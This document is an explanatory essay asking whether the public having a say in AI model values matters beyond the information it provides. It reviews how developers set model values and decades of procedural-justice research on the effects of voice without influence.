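# Does Giving People a Voice in Setting AI Values Matter Apart from the Information It Provides?

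## What would it mean for a say in AI values to matter apart from its information?

Companies that build AI models have to decide how those models behave, including whether a chatbot gives an opinion on abortion, how readily it refuses questions about weapons, and how far it defers to its user. Some of these companies have begun asking the public these questions. Researchers call this practice value elicitation, which means asking people what they want an AI system to do, or which values it should follow, so that the answers can guide its training or rules.

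The simplest reason for developers to ask people what values an AI model should have is to learn what they want. But even if the answers tell developers little, or come too late to change anything, there may still be reasons to ask. People may think better of a process that gave them a say, they may be more willing to accept a result they dislike, or they may have a claim to a say whatever the developer already knows. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied the effects of fair process since the 1970s. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews an enormous literature which finds that citizens care a great deal about how a decision is made, even when it goes against them. Whether that concern extends to the values of an AI model is a separate question, and its terms need to be clarified before evidence can help answer it.

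### How a model gets its values

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. The developer then shapes its answers through post-training. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid workers compare possible answers to the same request. The developer trains a second model to predict which answers the workers would prefer, then adjusts the original model until its answers score well on that prediction. In constitutional AI, the developer writes a list of principles, and a language model applies them to compare answers in place of the workers.

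The second method relies on a model specification, or constitution, a document that sets out how a developer wants its AI model to behave. These documents have become longer and more important. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that their main use is to create and grade training data, more than to give the model instructions to read. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained in January 2026 that Claude itself uses the constitution to write example conversations and rank possible responses, which can then train later versions. The wording of a principle can therefore affect many training examples.

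Few people write these texts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits five people as authors, along with several Claude models and many unnamed contributors, and presents itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude. OpenAI uses a broader internal process for its equivalent, the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version.

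Developers can take public input at several points. They could recruit raters from the general public. They could also survey people and turn their answers into amendments, as OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) did with about 1,000 participants, though the company kept the final decision. They could convene a mini-public, a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who deliberate and make recommendations. Once a model is in use, they can also collect complaints. A newer idea is to have an AI agent argue on each person's behalf, but most of the 746 people in the trial reported in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) preferred to take part themselves.

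### What a survey is worth as information

The information value of asking is the expected improvement in a decision from what the decision-maker learns. It equals the expected result of the best choice after learning the answer, minus the expected result of the best choice without it.

Suppose a developer must choose between two defaults, A and B, for how a model behaves unless the user asks for something else. The developer is 90% sure that most users prefer A. The right default is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. Without a survey, the developer picks A and can expect 0.9 × 100 = 90. With a perfect survey, it always picks the right default and gets 100, so the survey is worth 10. If the developer is already 99% sure, the same survey is worth only 1.

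Health economists use the same reasoning to decide how much research a new treatment deserves. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* explains that the expected cost of uncertainty depends on the chance that the present decision is wrong and on the consequences if it is. Further research should cost no more than that amount.

Real surveys fall well below the ceiling. Suppose a survey points to the right default only 80% of the time, and it points to B. The probability that A is right and the survey is wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while the probability that B is right and the survey is accurate is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. A is still more likely to be right, so the developer would keep A whatever the result, and the survey is worth nothing. In this simple case, a survey has value only when it is more reliable than the developer's own guess. A survey that is right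 95% of the time is worth 5 to the developer who is 90% sure and nothing to the developer who is 99% sure.

Suppose the survey costs 15. On these figures, even a perfect survey is worth less than that. But the figures might be wrong. Developers can be overconfident, and one that feels 99% sure but is right only 90% of the time will estimate the value of a perfect survey at a tenth of its true value. Respondents might suggest a default C that nobody at the company had thought of, or reveal that the minority who prefer B care about it far more than the majority care about A. Their answers might also help with next year's decisions. These are all good reasons to run the survey, but they are corrections to the estimate of what its information is worth. Anyone who thinks that a say matters apart from its information has to hold that it has some further value that even a fully corrected estimate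 leaves out.

A say in AI values could matter apart from its information in two ways. It could bring a further benefit. For instance, users who had a say might be more willing to live with a default they dislike, which could make a survey worth running even if no answer surprised anyone. Or giving people a say could be an obligation rather than a benefit to be weighed, just as a judge who is 99% sure of the verdict still has to let the defendant speak.

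### Information, control and being heard

Ordinary consultations give people several things at once. Later research separates them using a distinction drawn by the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. As Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) summarise it in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, process control is how far people can present their case before a decision, and decision control is whether they have any say in the decision itself. Process control is also called voice, and a binding vote is one form of decision control. Both differ from information, which the decision-maker gains.

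The difference shows most clearly in cases where one of them is present and another is missing.

| Procedure | What the developer learns | Participants' control over the outcome | Participants' chance to express their views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding vote with a predictable result | Almost nothing | Full, as a group | Small: a mark on a ballot |
| Survey that the developer may follow or ignore | Possibly a great deal | None | Yes, within the questions asked |
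| Hearing after the decision | Nothing that can affect the decision | None | Yes |
| Study of how people already use the model | Possibly a great deal | None | None |

A binding vote gives almost no information to a developer that is 99% sure of the result, but it still transfers power, because the developer would have to adopt the other option if users chose it. A developer may learn a lot from a survey and change its plans entirely, but the respondents cannot bind it to the results. A hearing held after the decision can neither inform that decision nor give participants control over it, so if the hearing still improves people's view of the process, the improvement has to come from the hearing itself.

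Such a hearing is honest if the company says openly that it has made its choice and wants to hear objections. If the company instead implies that the choice is still open, it is engaging in token consultation, which means asking for views while falsely implying that they have a real chance of affecting the decision. People given an ineffective voice sometimes react worse than people given none, a finding researchers call the frustration effect.

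Participants' own beliefs make it even harder to separate the value of having a say from the value of the information it provides. Brockner and Wiesenfeld cite an influential list of features that lead people to call a procedure fair, which includes basing decisions on accurate information. A person might therefore rate a consultation highly because it seems likely to produce a better-informed decision, or because it seems to offer some influence. A non-instrumental voice effect is a rise in perceived fairness or acceptance that comes from being heard rather than from expecting to change the outcome. To detect one, a researcher needs participants who know that their views cannot change anything. The effect is non-instrumental only from the participants' side, and it could be very useful to a company that wants its rules accepted.

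### Three claims that need separate tests

The idea that a say matters in its own right contains three claims, and each could be true without the others.

One claim about procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is made rather than of its result, is that people judge a process fairer when they have had a voice in it. Tests of this claim must control for outcome favourability, or how far a decision gives people what they wanted, because winners tend to approve of the procedure that let them win. The reactions of people who lost are therefore the most useful evidence. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 independent samples and found that the fairness of the procedure usually influenced people's reactions more when the outcome was bad for them. Their review covers many features of fair procedure, including advance notice and polite treatment, so this pattern alone does not show what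 voice contributes.

Another claim is that having a say changes what people do afterwards. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the acceptance of a decision by people who wanted a different one. This acceptance may be only an answer on a questionnaire, whereas compliance means acting in line with the decision. A person may call a rule fair on a questionnaire and then ignore it, or think it outrageous and follow it because there is no alternative.

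The remaining claim is the moral one that developers owe people a say, even if having one would not change how anyone feels or acts. No experiment can settle this, so it has to be judged by the philosophical arguments for such a right.

Two senses of legitimacy correspond to this division. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker or a decision deserves acceptance. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision-maker has the right to decide, whatever people believe. Writers on AI often use "legitimacy" for either. When Klingefjord and colleagues require that the values behind a model be legitimate, they mean that the people it affects should recognise and endorse them, which is close to the perceived sense. They interviewed 500 Americans about contested topics and asked them to vote on which values were wiser. Of the participants, 89% thought the result fair, even if their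 own value did not come out on top, which is an encouraging sign of losers' consent. But they had expressed their views, supplied the information and helped to determine the result, so we can't tell from the figure which of these they were responding to.

Frazier (2026) has the normative sense in mind in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*. A small and unrepresentative group, mostly company employees, drafts the constitutions of models that billions of people use, and in Frazier's view the word "constitution" presumes an authority that the public has not granted. Another 2026 article in Lawfare points out that these documents lack a democratic process that would signal the consent of the governed. High approval ratings would not answer either objection, because a company could be popular and still have no right to decide.

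Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, suggests where such a right might come from. A voter who disagrees with the result of an election can still have consented beforehand to the process of majority rule. Users who answer a developer's survey have usually not consented to any such process. Dai also cites the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that a democratic procedure has authority because it is likely to reach correct decisions. If Estlund is right, the moral claim depends at least partly on how well a procedure generally uses what people know, though not on what a single vote adds.

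### What compliance could mean for an AI model

Research on compliance grew up around law, where it is fairly clear that complying means doing what a rule says. Sevier (2019), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes a school of thought that wants people to obey voluntarily, because they believe legal institutions share their values, rather than out of fear of punishment. A model's values govern the model, not its users. When a chatbot declines a request, the rule has already taken effect and the user has nothing to obey. If compliance means anything here, it has to mean some other behaviour that helps keep the developer's decision in place.

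Continued use is the easiest form of acceptance to measure. A person who dislikes how a model handles politics can cancel a subscription or move to a competitor. But staying is weak evidence that someone accepts the model's values. People also stay because their employer chose the product or because it writes good code, and they may never have thought about its values.

Accepting a model's refusals is closer to obeying a law. Some users respond to a refusal by rewording the request or inventing a context until the model complies, and the more people do this, the less effective the restriction is. A fair test would compare how often users try to get around the same restriction when they have had a say in it and when they haven't. The results would need careful interpretation, because a nurse who rephrases a question about overdoses may only be correcting a mistaken refusal.

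OpenAI separates defaults, which users and the businesses building on its models can override, from hard rules, which they cannot. Someone who lost the argument over a default can often change the setting, but someone who lost over a hard rule has no permitted way to avoid it. Losers' consent is therefore most important for the hard rules, yet OpenAI has said that public input is less likely to change rules that rank higher in its hierarchy.

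The last form of compliance is political. OpenAI lists maintaining its "license to operate" among the goals of the Model Spec, and a company can lose that licence, in the broad sense, if enough people want legislators to take its decisions away. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which counts more than 50 member organisations, already objects that a handful of corporations are deciding how AI works. Consultation may do little to soften such opposition, because a survey reaches about a thousand people, and most of the voters, campaigners and legislators whose acceptance the company needs will never have taken part in one.

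## Do people judge a decision fairer when they are heard but cannot change it?

Psychologists broadly agree that people rate a procedure as fairer when they get a voice in it, although they have tested this mostly on students and employees. It is harder to establish whether this still holds when people can't change the outcome, because participants often keep hoping for influence after a researcher has ruled it out. The best evidence suggests that it does, but that the effect is much smaller than the most prominently reported figures for voice in general.

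### From the courtroom to "voice"

In the early 1970s, Thibaut and Walker simulated legal disputes and varied who had process control and who had decision control. Their main comparison was between the adversary procedure of American courts, in which the two sides present their own evidence, and the inquisitorial procedure of many European courts, in which the judge controls the investigation. The judge decides the verdict in both, but participants thought the adversary procedure was fairer and thought better of the verdicts it produced (Bobocel and Gosse, 2015, *Procedural Justice*). *Voice Content* (Menke, 1990) reports that a later study found the same preference in several countries, whichever kind of court each country used.

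Thibaut and Walker summarised this work in a 1975 book, also called *Procedural Justice*. They argued that disputants want to control the evidence because it shapes the verdict, and did not conclude that being heard matters in itself. A defendant with an alibi, for example, cannot decide the verdict but hopes the alibi will persuade the judge to acquit. Researchers call this the instrumental explanation. Studying the adversary procedure could not test this explanation, because what the disputants presented could always affect the result.

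In 1977 the psychologist Robert Folger extended the idea from legal disputes to how rewards are allocated, and began calling process control "voice", a word the economist Albert Hirschman had used for customers who complain to a company instead of taking their business elsewhere. Folger and his colleagues also coined the term "fair process effect" for the extra satisfaction people feel when they have a voice, although the same experiments produced early cases of the frustration effect.

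*Influence of Voice on Satisfaction with Leaders* (Tyler, Rasinski and Spodick, 1985) challenged the instrumental explanation, which holds that people value voice only as a way to influence decisions. Menke reports that voice raised ratings of fairness as much among people with low control over the decision as among people with high control. If people valued voice only for its influence, it should have raised ratings little among those with low control. Tyler and his colleagues concluded that people also value expressing their views for its own sake.

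Their three studies could not settle the question. Two were correlational, comparing how much say people thought they had with how fair they thought the procedure was. The causation could run the other way, since someone who already trusts a judge may be more likely to remember a proper hearing. The third study used a scenario, so people judged a procedure they had only imagined. Also, people with low control over a decision still have some control, and someone who sees a 5% chance of changing the decision may speak up for that chance. A cleaner test would put people through a real decision, let some of them speak only after it was final, and compare them with people who never spoke.

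### Speaking after the goal was fixed

Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They recruited 179 male students to make up class schedules, and an experimenter set a goal for how many each student should complete. Some students gave their opinions before the experimenter set the goal. Others gave theirs only after hearing the goal and being told it was fixed. The rest had no chance to comment. Within each group, some students received relevant information about the task, some irrelevant information and some none. Each of the nine combinations had about 20 students.

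| Average result | No voice | Voice after the decision | Voice before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated fairness of the procedure | 2.43 | 3.15 | 3.70 |
| Acceptance of the goal | 4.33 | 5.67 | 5.93 |
| Schedules completed | 4.67 | 5.85 | 6.58 |

Students who spoke after the decision rated the procedure 0.72 points fairer than students who never spoke (3.15 − 2.43). Because the goal was already fixed, Lind and his colleagues treated this gain as the symbolic part of the voice effect. Speaking before the decision added another 0.55 points (3.70 − 3.15), which they treated as the instrumental part. By this calculation, the symbolic part makes up 57% of the total gain of 1.27 points. By the same subtraction, voice after the decision accounts for 1.34 of the 1.60-point rise in goal acceptance and 1.18 of the 1.91 extra schedules.

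This arithmetic assumes that students who spoke after the announcement felt no influence over the goal, but they reported more control than students who never spoke. If 0.09 of the 0.72 points came from a feeling of control, the symbolic part would fall to 0.63 and the instrumental part would rise to 0.64, making the instrumental part slightly larger.

Voice explained 19% of the variation in fairness ratings, but only 3% once the researchers adjusted for how much control people felt they had. They concluded that feelings of control account for some of the voice effect but not all of it. Taken at face value, though, the analysis leaves voice explaining only about a sixth as much of the variation as before.

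This adjustment may remove too much. Students who felt well treated may have given higher marks on every question, including those about control. Students might also count giving an opinion as a kind of control, whether or not it could change the goal. In either case, the adjustment would remove part of the effect the researchers were looking for. It could also remove too little, because a few questionnaire items measure a feeling of control imperfectly, and whatever they miss stays in the remaining .03.

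The result for students who spoke before the decision is also hard to interpret, because they then saw the experimenter lower the goal. Their extra 0.55 points reflect the hope of influence, an easier goal, and visible proof that somebody had listened. A developer that consults people in advance and then changes nothing should not expect the same gain. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to being heard after a decision, but it doesn't show how much of that response would remain if they were fully convinced that they could no longer change it.

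### Does voice work by raising people's hopes?

Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, point to earlier research in which people who spoke after a decision often thought they might still affect the outcome. The researchers therefore gave some people a voice before a decision, asked everyone how likely they were to get what they wanted, and checked whether these expectations explained the fairness ratings.

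In the first experiment, 129 students had five minutes to list uses for a cardboard box. The experimenter said the more creative half would each win $5. Students in the voice group then had four minutes to explain in writing why their ideas deserved to win. The others learned that participants normally get this chance but that the experimenter had decided to skip it, and they wrote about their home towns instead. All the students rated the procedure before they heard the results.

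Only half the contestants could win, so giving all of them a voice could not improve everyone's chances. Students with a voice were still more optimistic about winning, and voice explained nearly 10% of the variation in expectations. They also rated the procedure fairer than students without one did, at 6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale. Voice explained about 3% of the variation in these ratings, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = .041). Optimism does not explain the difference, because the correlation between expecting to win and finding the procedure fair was only .035.

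The second experiment, with 355 participants, included a group who had no voice and were never told about one. This separates the effect of receiving a voice from the effect of being refused it. People rated fairness at 6.58 on average when they had a voice, 6.28 when nobody had mentioned one, and 6.09 when they were explicitly refused one. The gain from voice was 0.49 points compared with refusal but only 0.30 compared with no mention, and Hildreth and colleagues report the smaller gain as only marginally significant. Some of the apparent benefit of being heard may therefore come from refusal making a decision seem less fair. The evidence for this is weak, because the 0.19-point gap between the two groups without a voice could be due to chance.

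The smaller comparison is more relevant to AI developers because most people who use a chatbot have neither asked for a say in its values nor been refused one. The kind of voice people had was also close to what developers offer, since writing on a form for four minutes is more like answering an online survey than appearing in court.

These experiments rule out one instrumental explanation, that people like voice because it makes them expect to win. They don't show how people react when voice can't change the decision, because participants wrote their explanations before the judging and had good reason to think the judge would read them.

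The fairness ratings also did not capture how losers reacted. After announcing the results, which they had actually assigned at random, the researchers asked the second group of participants how they felt about the session and the experimenter. Winners averaged 6.17 and losers 5.51. This 0.66 gap was about twice the 0.32 gap between people who had a voice and people who had been refused one.

### Having the chance to speak and taking it

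So far, "voice" has meant both the opportunity to speak and the act of speaking. Research on fairness at work mostly studies the opportunity. *When Voice Matters* (Bashshur and Oc, 2015) surveyed a literature of more than 1,000 studies of voice in organisations and found that very few of the fairness studies looked at what people said or did. The distinction matters for public consultation because far more people can be invited to comment than will comment.

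In *Action or opportunity*, Avery (2000) tested the effect of being able to speak separately from the effect of speaking, with 100 undergraduates. Students who had an opportunity to speak thought the procedure fairer, but whether they spoke did not predict their ratings. If the same is true outside the laboratory, the effect would not come from the relief of expressing an opinion. An open comment period could then improve people's view of a decision even if most of them never use it, provided they know it exists.

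A follow-up by Avery and Quiñones (2002), *Disentangling the effects of voice*, complicates this. In it, 102 students took part in a simulated project to design a university orientation week. The researchers distinguished between the students' real opportunity to speak, the opportunity they thought they had, how much they said, and whether it could make a difference. Perceived opportunity predicted judgments of fairness even after the researchers controlled for real opportunity. A company could therefore run a generous consultation and gain little from it if people never noticed that they were free to speak.

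The effect of speaking depended on whether it could make a difference. Fairness ratings were lowest among students who had been denied an opportunity, felt they had little chance to speak, and still said a great deal to no effect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always benefit from expressing themselves. But the students chose how much to say, and those who kept talking after a refusal may have been the ones who already resented it. Resentment would then explain both the talking and the low ratings. The sample was also small for a finding that depends on several conditions at once, and some analyses used only 81 students.

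### Promising people more or less influence

Researchers can also give everyone a voice and vary how much influence it is supposed to have. If people value voice only for its influence, they should rate the decision as fairer when their voice is supposed to have more.

Geddes, Merriman and colleagues (2003), in *SELF APPRAISAL ‘VOICE’ AND PERCEPTIONS OF JUSTICE*, asked participants in two studies to appraise their own written assignments, and promised them one of three levels of influence over the final evaluation, assigned at random. Participants who appreciated having a voice thought the process and the result fairer, but how much impact they believed their appraisal would have did not predict either judgement. The first finding is weak evidence, because people who are glad of a chance to speak would probably also think the process fair. The second is more informative, because we would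 expect a link between perceived impact and fairness if the instrumental explanation were right.

Menke, by contrast, found that students rated an appraisal procedure as fairer when they had reason to believe that their comments could affect the outcome. In the experiment, 104 students played employees of a parcel company. They read about the firm and their own supposed performance, watched a recorded appraisal interview, and filled in a comment form. They also rated the procedure as fairer when the supervisor treated them well. Students with and without influence wrote much the same kinds of comments, although Menke had expected those without it to vent their feelings and those with it to argue their case.

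The two results are less contradictory than they look. Everyone in both experiments had some form of voice, so neither compared being heard without influence to not being heard. They measured only the effect of additional influence, and Menke's finding fits the extra 0.55 points that Lind and his colleagues observed for voice before a decision. Role-playing may also explain some of the difference. A student who imagines being an employee might reason that influence ought to matter, while a student whose own essay is under review may focus on other things.

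### Evidence from real appraisals

Performance appraisals let researchers study voice when something is at stake, because an employee discusses the past year with a manager, who then decides on a rating that may affect pay or promotion. Korsgaard and Roberson (1995), in *Procedural Justice in Performance Evaluation*, distinguished employees' sense that they could influence the appraisal from their sense that they had been able to express their views. Employees' sense of influence was more closely associated with their reactions to the outcome, while their sense of having expressed their views was more closely associated with trust in the manager.

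This result often serves as field evidence that being heard has value in itself. But Noeverman (2010), in *Not Just Because it is Fair*, points out that Korsgaard and Roberson never measured how fair employees thought the procedure was. Noeverman measured this in a survey of 60 early-career accountants. They tended to give higher fairness ratings when they had more of either kind of voice, holding the other constant, and when they received better feedback. This is what we would expect if people value being heard apart from any influence it gives them, but a survey of 60 people in one profession can't show that being heard caused the higher ratings.

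Larger bodies of data have the same weakness. *Participation in the performance appraisal process and employee reactions* (Cawley, Keeping and Levy, 1998) combined 27 field studies and found a correlation of .61 between taking part in an appraisal and reacting well to it, after correcting for measurement error. Noeverman reports that in this analysis, participating to influence the decision and participating to express a view were both strongly linked to perceived fairness.

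However, good managers may both invite comments and earn employees' trust in other ways. The employees with the most say would then also be the most satisfied, even if the invitation had no effect. A later meta-analysis, *The social context of performance appraisal and appraisal reactions* (2012), gives this explanation some support. It found that reactions to appraisals were more strongly associated with the quality of the relationship between employee and supervisor than with participation. Appraisals are also a poor model of a hearing that comes too late to affect the decision, because the manager can usually still change the rating when the employee speaks.

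### How large and how reliable is the effect?

*Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001), a meta-analysis of 183 studies of fairness in organisations, describes the voice effect as one of the most replicated findings in research on justice. Bashshur and Oc compare its results with those of another large meta-analysis from the same year, by Cohen-Charash and Spector. The correlation between voice and the perceived fairness of the process was .51 in one and .52 in the other. The correlation with the perceived fairness of the outcome was lower, at .34 and .20 respectively.

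A correlation of .51 means that voice accounts for about 26% of the variation in fairness ratings. In the experiments by Hildreth and colleagues, it accounted for about 3%, a correlation of roughly .17. Much of this gap probably comes from how researchers measure voice. Field studies usually ask employees both whether they had a say and whether the process was fair, so employees who generally think well of their employer tend to answer yes to both. The meta-analyses also correct their correlations upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires. Experimenters decide at random who gets a voice, which removes the influence of prior opinion, but participants get only a few minutes with a stranger.

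The .51 figure pools people who could change a decision with people who could not, so it does not estimate the non-instrumental effect. In an ordinary workplace, many employees who speak up have some hope of influencing the decision. The closest to a direct estimate is the range that Lind and his colleagues left open, from 0.72 points if feelings of control are ignored to 3% of the variation if they are taken out completely.

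The voice effect has also failed to appear in some studies. Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues (1996), in *Elaborating Procedural Fairness*, acknowledged that conflicting data had called the role of voice into question. In accounting research, Tim Lindquist reported in 1995 that people who could comment on their production targets were more satisfied than people who could only vote on them, but most follow-up studies did not find this. Lindquist and Rausch (2021), in *The Impact Of Procedural And Distributive Justice On Satisfaction And Manufacturing Performance*, suspected that the later researchers had used different measures and had often replaced the original manual task with a mental one.

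Lindquist and Rausch repeated the experiment with the original procedures. Participants who had only a voice were again more satisfied with difficult targets, and with the task itself, than participants who had only a vote or no input at all. The researchers suggest that participants saw the vote as a pretence of participation, which may explain why it did less than a chance to comment even though it looks like the stronger form of influence. However, the replication came from the original researcher, and being satisfied with a target is different from thinking it fair. If the result appears only with a manual task and one set of questions, it also gives little reason to expect the same from people who answer a survey about a chatbot.

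## Why would being heard matter when it changes nothing?

Psychologists have offered four main explanations for why people rate a decision as fairer after speaking too late to change it. The control account is Thibaut and Walker's instrumental explanation plus the claim that some people think they have influence even when they have none. Under the group-value account, also called the relational account, people take a hearing as a sign that their group respects them. Under the value-expressive account, people value speaking their minds for its own sake. Under the uncertainty account, people who don't know whether to trust an authority use the chance to speak to judge whether it is trustworthy.

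All four can explain why a hearing without influence might help, but they differ over when it should.

| Account | A hearing without influence should help when people... | It should do little when people... |
|---|---|---|
| Control | wrongly think they have influence | are convinced that they have none |
| Group-value | see the authority as part of their own group | see the authority as an outsider |
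| Value-expressive | have something they want to say | have no strong opinion, or stay silent |
| Uncertainty | don't know whether to trust the authority | have already made up their minds about it |

### Do people overestimate their influence?

When people have an advantage, they often forget that their rivals have it too. Hildreth and colleagues cite an experiment in which students estimated that they had a 70% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz about television sitcoms, but only a 6% chance in a quiz about Amazonian plants, even though both students would face the same questions. Hildreth and colleagues give the same explanation for the optimism of students who had a voice in the researchers' own creativity contests.

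The control account is therefore right about what people expect, but these hopes do little to explain ratings of fairness. The second contest confirmed this, as the correlation between the two was only .115.

Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska, in *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers*, tested whether the benefit of voice depends on getting a good result. Two players earned 2,000 points (10 euros) between them by counting zeros on a screen, with one doing three times as much of the work as the other. A third player, who had no money at stake, then divided the points. In some groups, the player who did more work could first propose a fair split, either as a number alone or with a written message. In the other groups, that player had no say.

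The harder-working player then received another 1,000 points and could give some of them to the person who had divided the money. Players without a voice gave 103 points on average. Those who had named a number gave 210, and those who had also written a message gave 181. Players chose a gift for each of the 21 possible splits before they learned the real one, and the average gift was higher with a voice even for splits that left them with less than half. The difference was not statistically significant for the very worst splits, but voice never made players significantly less generous.

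Players with a voice rated their influence at about 5 out of 10, compared with 1.9 for players without one. Yet they did not expect more money. They predicted a share of about 1,230 points, while players without a voice predicted 1,334. This is hard to explain if people value voice only for the outcomes it brings. However, the players spoke before the decision, so they could have affected it, and they chose their gifts before knowing whether they had lost. The result also came almost entirely from women, whose gifts more than doubled when they had a voice, while men gave about 100 points either way. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and it rests on only 88 players across the three groups.

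People might also value a sense of control apart from what it gets them. Van Prooijen's *Procedural Justice as Autonomy Regulation* reports three studies of whether people care more about procedures when they lack freedom of choice. Those with little autonomy in their lives were more sensitive to differences in procedure. The second study found a similar pattern when the researcher gave or withheld a choice unrelated to the outcome of the decision. Such a choice can't improve anyone's result, so these people seem to have wanted control for its own sake. This could also explain why the students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment reported more control after commenting on a goal that was already fixed.

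*Justice and the hedonic principle*, a short 2012 summary of experiments by Van Prooijen, Karremans and Van Beest (2006), reports that being given or refused a voice affects people's fairness judgments more when they are in an "approach" state, pursuing something good rather than avoiding something bad. This fits the control account, since such people have something to gain by speaking, but it fits the value-expressive account about as well, since they may simply be keener to speak.

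### Is a hearing a sign of belonging?

Suppose a town council has already decided to close a road and then holds a meeting for residents. A resident who objects can't save the road, but she may leave thinking that the council takes people like her seriously. On the group-value account, that is why the meeting seems fair. As Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) describe it, people call a procedure fair when it reassures them that the group will not exclude them or give them second-class status. Platow, Huo and colleagues (2013) distinguish this symbolic benefit from the material one, which is that voice can help people get what they want for themselves or their group.

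If being heard shows people that they belong, it should matter who is listening. In *Two experimental tests of relational models of procedural justice*, Platow, Eggins and colleagues (2013) varied whether an authority who let participants speak, but gave them no influence, belonged to their own group. The groups were universities in a laboratory experiment in Australia and religions in a scenario that participants read in India. Both sets of participants felt more respected and rated the treatment as fairer when the authority belonged to their group. The Indian participants also said they would be relatively likely to protest after being heard without influence by an outsider, and relatively unlikely to do so if the listener was from their own group.

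The control account would not predict this difference, because the hearing had no influence in either case. But people may judge their own side's authorities more kindly whatever those authorities do, so a difference between two listeners doesn't show how much either hearing achieved compared with no hearing at all.

Hildreth and colleagues measured the sense of belonging more directly. They asked their second group of participants ten questions, including how valued the session had made them feel and whether the experimenter cared about their well-being. The average was 5.63 out of 8 for people with a voice, 5.49 for people who had never heard of one, and 5.23 for people whom the experimenter had refused one. Feeling valued statistically explained why people with a voice rated the contest as fairer than people who had been refused one did, but it did not explain the smaller difference between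 people with a voice and people who had never heard of one.

This suggests that refusing people a voice can insult them even if inviting them to speak does little to make them feel valued. The researchers point out that their participants probably didn't expect a voice, and that where people do expect one, not being offered it might feel like a refusal. Their statistical explanation also has a weakness, because participants rated how valued they felt and how fair the procedure was in the same sitting. The two ratings had a correlation of .674, but anyone who liked the experimenter would probably have rated both highly.

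*How do people react to negative procedures?* (Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and colleagues, 2006) offers more evidence that refusals can carry a message about group membership. In one experiment, participants reacted worst when an experimenter from another group refused them a voice but gave one to someone else from outside the participants' group. The same refusal seems to hurt more when people have reason to suspect bias.

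*Non-instrumental voice and extra-role behaviour* (Platow et al., 2006) reports two experiments in which having a voice made people more willing to do helpful things that nobody required of them, even when that voice carried no power. In the second experiment, people's judgments of fairness explained the extra help, but their feelings of respect and their identification with the group did not. That is hard for the group-value account to explain, because it holds that a powerless hearing works by making people feel respected.

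The authority may also need to know whom it is listening to. If a manager doesn't know that a caller is an employee, the caller can't take the manager's patience as a sign of respect for employees. *Authorities' knowledge of shared group membership and its effects*, by Platow, Brewer and Eggins, examines whether an authority's awareness of a shared group changes what people infer from a fair hearing.

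### Is speaking worth something in itself?

A good test of the value-expressive account would let people speak to someone other than the decision-maker. Then they could neither influence the decision nor learn what the decision-maker thinks of them. Ong, Riyanto and Sheffrin, in *How does voice matter?*, came close to such a test with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The smallest offer a player will accept therefore measures how much unfairness that player will tolerate when money is at stake.

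Kleine and colleagues report that players who gave their opinion to the experimenter were willing to accept less than players who gave no opinion, while players who gave it to the proposer, who had the power to decide, held out for more. Speaking therefore seems to have had value even when the proposer never heard it. They also cite an experiment by Xiao and Houser in which players who could comment only after the offer was final were again more likely to accept low offers. These results weaken the group-value explanation but don't rule it out, because the experimenter might still count as an authority whose attention feels respectful.

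Kleine and colleagues then tested whether voice simply puts people in a generous mood. In new sessions, players could give points to a hunger charity instead of to the person who had divided the money. Players who had named a fair split gave 197 points on average and players without a voice gave 184, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The earlier generosity therefore looks more like appreciation of the person who had listened than the result of a better mood from speaking. With about 30 givers in each group, though, the test could have missed a modest effect.

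In the original sessions, players with a voice tended to rate the procedure as fairer than players without one did. The charity sessions did not repeat this result either: the two groups' ratings did not differs significantly, although the opportunity to speak was the same. Avery found that the opportunity to speak raised fairness ratings but that actually speaking did not predict them, which is a further problem for the idea that expression itself produces the effect of having a voice.

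People may care about expressing themselves mainly when they don't expect to change the outcome. Barry and Shapiro's *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) reports two laboratory studies of what makes people with a grievance want to speak to an authority. Reasons unrelated to influence mattered more when people had little hope of influence. For example, an employee with no chance of reversing a decision may still want the manager to know that it was wrong, while one with a real chance may think mostly about winning. What people hoped to achieve by speaking also depended on the motives they saw behind the authority's actions. These results concern the desire to speak, not whether people feel better afterwards.

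### Does voice stand in for trust?

On the uncertainty account, people use the fairness of a procedure as a shortcut for deciding whether to trust the authority behind it. Researchers call this shortcut the fairness heuristic. People depend on bosses, courts and governments that could exploit them, and they can rarely check the motives of those in charge. They can more easily see whether an authority lets them speak.

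If this is right, voice should matter less to people who already have better evidence. In *When do we need procedural fairness?*, Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind (1998) found that voice had a stronger effect on people who did not know whether an authority was trustworthy than on people who did. A wish for respect or self-expression would not obviously produce this pattern, because someone who already trusts a manager can still want to be heard. De Cremer and Van Hiel (2008) list knowing whether an authority is trustworthy among the conditions under which fair procedures matter less, along with considering the decision unimportant.

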